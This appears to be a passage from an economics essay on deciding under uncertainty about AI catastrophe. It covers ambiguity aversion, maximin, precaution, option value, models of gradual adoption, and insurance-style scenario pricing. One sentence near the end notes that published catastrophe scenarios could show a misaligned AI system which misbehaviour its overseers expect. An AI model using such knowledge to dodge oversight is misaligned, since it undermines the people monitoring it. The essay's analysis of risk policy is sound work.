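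Many people also choose differently in the two situations. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability can explain this, because anyone who thinks the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below one half must think the chance of drawing black is above one half. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

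### Giving more weight to the worse estimate

The best-known way to include ambiguity aversion in a calculation is the "smooth" model that Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. It has two stages. The decision-maker first calculates expected utility separately under each expert's probability. She then passes each result through a second curved function, φ, and averages the results:

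value = sum over experts of (trust in the expert) × φ(expected utility if that expert is right)

Because φ is concave, an improvement counts for more if the pessimistic expert is right, just as a dollar counts for more in a poor outcome under ordinary concave utility.

For the two groups of experts above, let utility be 1 without a disaster and 0 with one. Expected utility is then 0.999 if the optimists are right and 0.9 if the pessimists are. Let φ(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures ambiguity aversion. The slope of φ is x^−η, so the pessimists' estimate gets (0.999/0.9)^η times as much weight as the optimists'. The last column of the table shows the probability a person without ambiguity aversion would have to assign to a disaster to place the same value on a measure that cuts the risk by a small percentage.

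| Ambiguity aversion (η) | Weight on the pessimists | Probability used in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 5.05 percent |
| 1 | 53 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 10 | 74 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 20 | 89 percent | 8.9 percent |
| 50 | 99.5 percent | 9.9 percent |

However large η is, the probability used in the decision cannot exceed the pessimists' estimate of 10 percent. Ambiguity aversion can therefore double the weight of the disaster in this example but not multiply it by ten, so it matters less than the disagreements about the value of life. It also does not affect the value of a measure that lowers the probability by the same number of percentage points whichever group is right, because its benefit is not ambiguous.

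Supporters of the model argue that a person with no good grounds for a single probability need not act as if she had one. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein replied in 2009 that ambiguity-averse people can refuse free information or change their plans for no good reason. It is also unclear what value of η a government should use. Most of the evidence comes from small bets in laboratories, and the results are more mixed for losses than for gains.

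### Planning for the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The political philosopher John Rawls defended using it to choose the basic rules of a society under three conditions: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have intolerable results. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the same conditions to defend a limited form of the precautionary principle in environmental policy.

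Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers maximin a terrible rule for regulation in general but attractive in some circumstances. In a 2020 article called *Maximin*, he lists four:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is improbable but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost in expected value.
- The distribution of outcomes has a fat tail.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty and cannot assign probabilities.

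In the first two cases, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends prevention, so maximin adds little. It makes a difference in the last two, but Sunstein warns against using it there when prevention is very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. He notes that some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of "miracles", the opposite of worst cases.

AI meets the condition about uncertainty better than the condition about costs. Rawls also requires that people care little about further gains, which is doubtful for someone with a disease that AI might help to cure. Maximin cannot rank two options that have the same worst case. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause extinction even if nobody built advanced AI, so someone who strictly followed maximin would be indifferent between building advanced AI and banning it.

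In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme version, which evaluates each option using the most pessimistic probability that a reasonable person might hold. In the example above, that means using 10 percent. This version distinguishes between higher and lower extinction risks, but someone has to decide which probabilities are reasonable.

### Precaution against precaution

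The precautionary principle is a family of rules that vary in strength. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under that version, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology.

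*The right way to regulate AI*, published in the Oman Observer, describes the signatories of the March 2023 "pause" letter as following this principle. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to develop safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The companies did not visibly pause. The standard would have been hard to meet, because a short safe record can prove little.

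Sunstein's main objection to the stronger versions is that they can forbid every option, including the precaution itself. Delay can also do irreversible harm because, as Bostrom argues, people alive today could die before advanced AI arrives to help them. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost.

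The objection defeats a rule that prohibits anything with a possible catastrophic outcome, but it does not show that the harms on each side are equal. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that when a loss is final, uncertainty is a reason to spend more on prevention, because people cannot learn from the failure and try again. That argument depends on irreversibility, which economists have a more exact way to account for.

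### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry, working separately, showed that an irreversible decision carries a hidden loss, because the decision-maker can no longer act on new information. A government that waits to dam a valley can still build next year, but if it builds today, it can't use what it might learn by then. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even if the government is not risk-averse and the project looks worthwhile on average.

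Suppose a technology produces benefits of 10 a year and society is deciding whether to use it over the next two years. There is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 30 a year. Using it for one year is worth 1 on average, since the expected damage is 9. If society adopts it now and cannot stop, the two years are worth 2. If society waits a year and learns whether the technology is harmful, it gives up the first year but adopts the technology in the second only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 7, because there is a 70 percent chance of a benefit of 10.

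The difference of 5 is the value of keeping the option open. It would be zero if society could learn nothing by waiting or could abandon a harmful technology without loss.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology has many harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" reveals this at an unknown date, and some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Those sectors suffer damage forever, in proportion to how powerful the technology has become.

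Time without a disaster is good news. In the main example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever come is 20 percent, and if one is coming, the average wait for it is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster the chance falls to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. The planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > (chance per year of a disaster) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss if stuck)

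Sectors where misuse would do little damage should therefore adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the adopting sectors would be stuck and that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table applies their rule to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Growth of the new technology | Safest sector adopts | Most dangerous sector adopts |
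|---|---|---|
| 2.6 percent a year | after 18 years | after 43 years |
| 3.8 percent a year | after 9 years | after 59 years |

Faster growth speeds up adoption in the safest sectors but delays it in the most dangerous ones. Misuse does more damage as the technology becomes more capable, so faster growth increases future losses. For example, a yearly loss discounted at 4 percent is worth 71 times its first year's value if it grows at 2.6 percent, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 percent. A short delay also matters less when most of the technology's benefits lie in the future. If misuse would destroy less than the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption even in the most dangerous sectors.

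The dates depend on the generous assumption that the old technology starts out as productive as the new one, so society gives up nothing at first by waiting. If the new technology were 20 percent more productive from the start, with growth of 2.6 percent, the safest sector should adopt it after about 3 years and the most dangerous after about 35.

Companies would adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. In one illustration, the damage to a sector is five times output, but the company would bear only about 2.2 times output. With slow growth, the most dangerous sector would then adopt after about 31 years, 12 years too early. A separate tax on each sector could correct this, but a single tax on all sectors might not, because it cannot change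 the order in which they adopt. Regulators could instead let low-risk sectors adopt freely and bar the others from adopting until a set date, although they would need to know roughly where the worst damage would occur.

The model also leaves out much of what matters for extinction. Its planner is risk-neutral, and the discount rate must exceed the technology's growth rate, which excludes the growth of 10 or 30 percent a year in the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner. Most importantly, in the model a sector that hasn't adopted the technology suffers no damage. In reality, a company's experimental system could cause a catastrophe even if no hospital or bank used it, and slower adoption would not prevent that.

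### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the optimal rate depends heavily on this assumption. It contrasts "lab learning", in which researchers can find problems before release, with learning by doing, in which problems appear only when people use the technology.

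The earlier example, in which a technology has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, gives these values for the two years:

| | Adopt fully now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, evidence arrives without use | 2 | 7 |
| Irreversible, evidence comes only from use | 2 | 1 |
| Reversible, evidence arrives without use | 8 | 7 |
| Reversible, evidence comes only from use | 8 | 1 |

Waiting is better only in the first row. If evidence comes only from use, society learns nothing by waiting a year. In the second row, partial adoption is better than either option. If the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to use, as Gans assumes, society should begin at 58 percent of full adoption, which is worth about 3.

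If society can reverse its decision, it may be right to try a technology whose expected harm in the first year exceeds its expected benefit. In this example, expected harm is greater once the chance of harm is above 33 percent, but a trial is worthwhile up to 50 percent because a successful one allows a second year of safe use.

The better model for AI depends on the harm. Researchers can test in advance whether a system will help someone make a weapon. Gans points out that it is harder to predict how a new social media algorithm will change people's behaviour, or whether students will learn less once AI can write their essays. His argument depends on people surviving the harm and being able to respond to it, so it fails for extinction, where the first clear evidence from use could be the catastrophe. Early use would still help if smaller accidents gave warning of larger ones, which is a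 reason to release systems in stages and investigate minor failures.

Delay is also useful only if someone uses the time to learn. Gans therefore recommends improving laboratory tests and supporting several approaches to building AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant approach turns out to be dangerous.

### Counting the same danger twice

Each of these rules adds caution to an estimate of the danger, which is a mistake if the estimate is already cautious. Suppose an analyst thinks an AI disaster requires three things to go wrong, each with a 10 percent chance. The probability of all three is 0.1 percent. If she doubles each figure to be safe, her answer becomes 0.8 percent. An official who doesn't know she did this might double her answer because the evidence is poor, and the final figure would be 16 times the analyst's real estimate.

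Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser described this problem in American regulation in 1986. They argued that cautious assumptions at every step do not even make people safer overall, because they direct money towards poorly understood dangers and away from larger, well-understood ones.

The remedy is for analysts to report their best estimate and its range, and for the decision-maker to add any extra weight once and openly. This is difficult with surveys of AI researchers, because nobody knows whether a respondent who answers 10 percent is giving a best guess or signalling that the risk is too high to ignore.

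### Very small probabilities of vast losses

If a loss is large enough, a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. Physicists faced this problem before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider in 2000. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched into strange matter and destroy the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical observations to argue that the chance over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and described this as a safe limit.

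Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000. Kent did not claim the risk was this high. The limits rule out only larger risks, which would have left visible traces, and the second group also had strong theoretical reasons to think a disaster impossible. He complained that physicists had called the bounds reassuring without asking what level of risk the public should accept.

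He calculated that to be consistent with radiation safety rules, the risk could be no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Probably no one could show that an experiment meets this standard. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when a scientific argument gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually much higher than that probability.

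Counting future generations makes the problem worse. The Australian Treasury lecture mentions an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one, which would mean about 10^29 of them. Even a 1 in 10^15 chance of losing them all would be an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, far more than the number of people alive today. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such arithmetic override every ordinary need.

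### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

One proposed solution is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die in the next day. He thought such a man would ignore that risk. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion. American regulators have often treated a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million as too small to matter.

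Whether a risk falls below Buffon's threshold depends on how one divides it up. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over a century is above the threshold, but the chance in any single year, about 1 in 100,000, is below it. Small risks also accumulate. If 20,000 laboratories each took a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing a deadly virus, every laboratory could ignore its own risk, yet there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one release.

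Abandoning expected value also has drawbacks, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Suppose a series of gambles starts with a certain prize, and each gamble after that has a 1 percent lower chance of winning than the one before but a prize 1,000 times better. Each gamble looks like an improvement on the last, but after 2,000 steps the certain prize has become a 1 in 500 million chance of a vast one. Someone who rejects that final gamble must either reject one of the steps, even though it offers an enormous gain for a slight extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

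Whether to ignore very small probabilities does not matter to the overall question, because current estimates of AI risk are not that small. The median answers of 5 and 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers are at least 500 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Even someone who thought these answers were 100 times too high would be left with a risk above the threshold, so they could doubt the evidence for the estimates but not dismiss them as negligible.

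The issue does arise for individual projects. If Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI safety programme had a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, it would pass their cost-benefit test, which requires only 1 in 65,000, but Buffon's rule would exclude it. This suggests that any threshold should apply to the total risk a society faces rather than to the reduction each measure achieves. Fanaticism remains a danger in arguments that multiply a tiny change in risk by trillions of future lives.

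### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to produce better probabilities rather than a rule for deciding without them. One team writes a detailed story about a possible AI catastrophe. A separate group with insurance experience then estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it and commissions another story. Over time, the total comes to include events that nobody had thought of before.

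The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but insurers can work out which customers have property or employees in the area.

Suppose the underwriters give an AI scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and expect it to cause $200 billion of damage if it happens. The scenario would add $200 million a year to the total expected damage. An analyst who relies on past events and has a one in four chance of thinking of this scenario would leave out $150 million of that on average. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that such an analyst underestimates the danger. They also argue that separating the writers from the underwriters guards against exaggeration, because underwriters can give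 a frightening but implausible story a probability close to zero.

The mathematical result depends on the underwriters being right on average. If they overestimated the probability in this example by a factor of five, the total would be too high by $800 million, a larger error than leaving the scenario out. One reason to expect overestimates is that, as psychologists have found, people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. The underwriters would also have to judge the probability of a whole class of similar attacks, since a bomb at one exact corner and time is almost impossible. They would then have to avoid counting overlapping stories twice.

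The terrorism exercise offers little evidence on this point, because insurers are mainly asked for losses rather than probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that published scenarios could give attackers ideas or show a misaligned AI system what misbehaviour its overseers expect, and that some dangers would remain unimagined.

Their paper is theoretical and reports no trial of the full procedure. They write that the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it. A trial could begin with less severe events that happen often enough to test forecasts, such as AI-assisted fraud or failures of widely used AI services. If the underwriters forecast those well, there would be some reason to trust their forecasts of events too rare to check.
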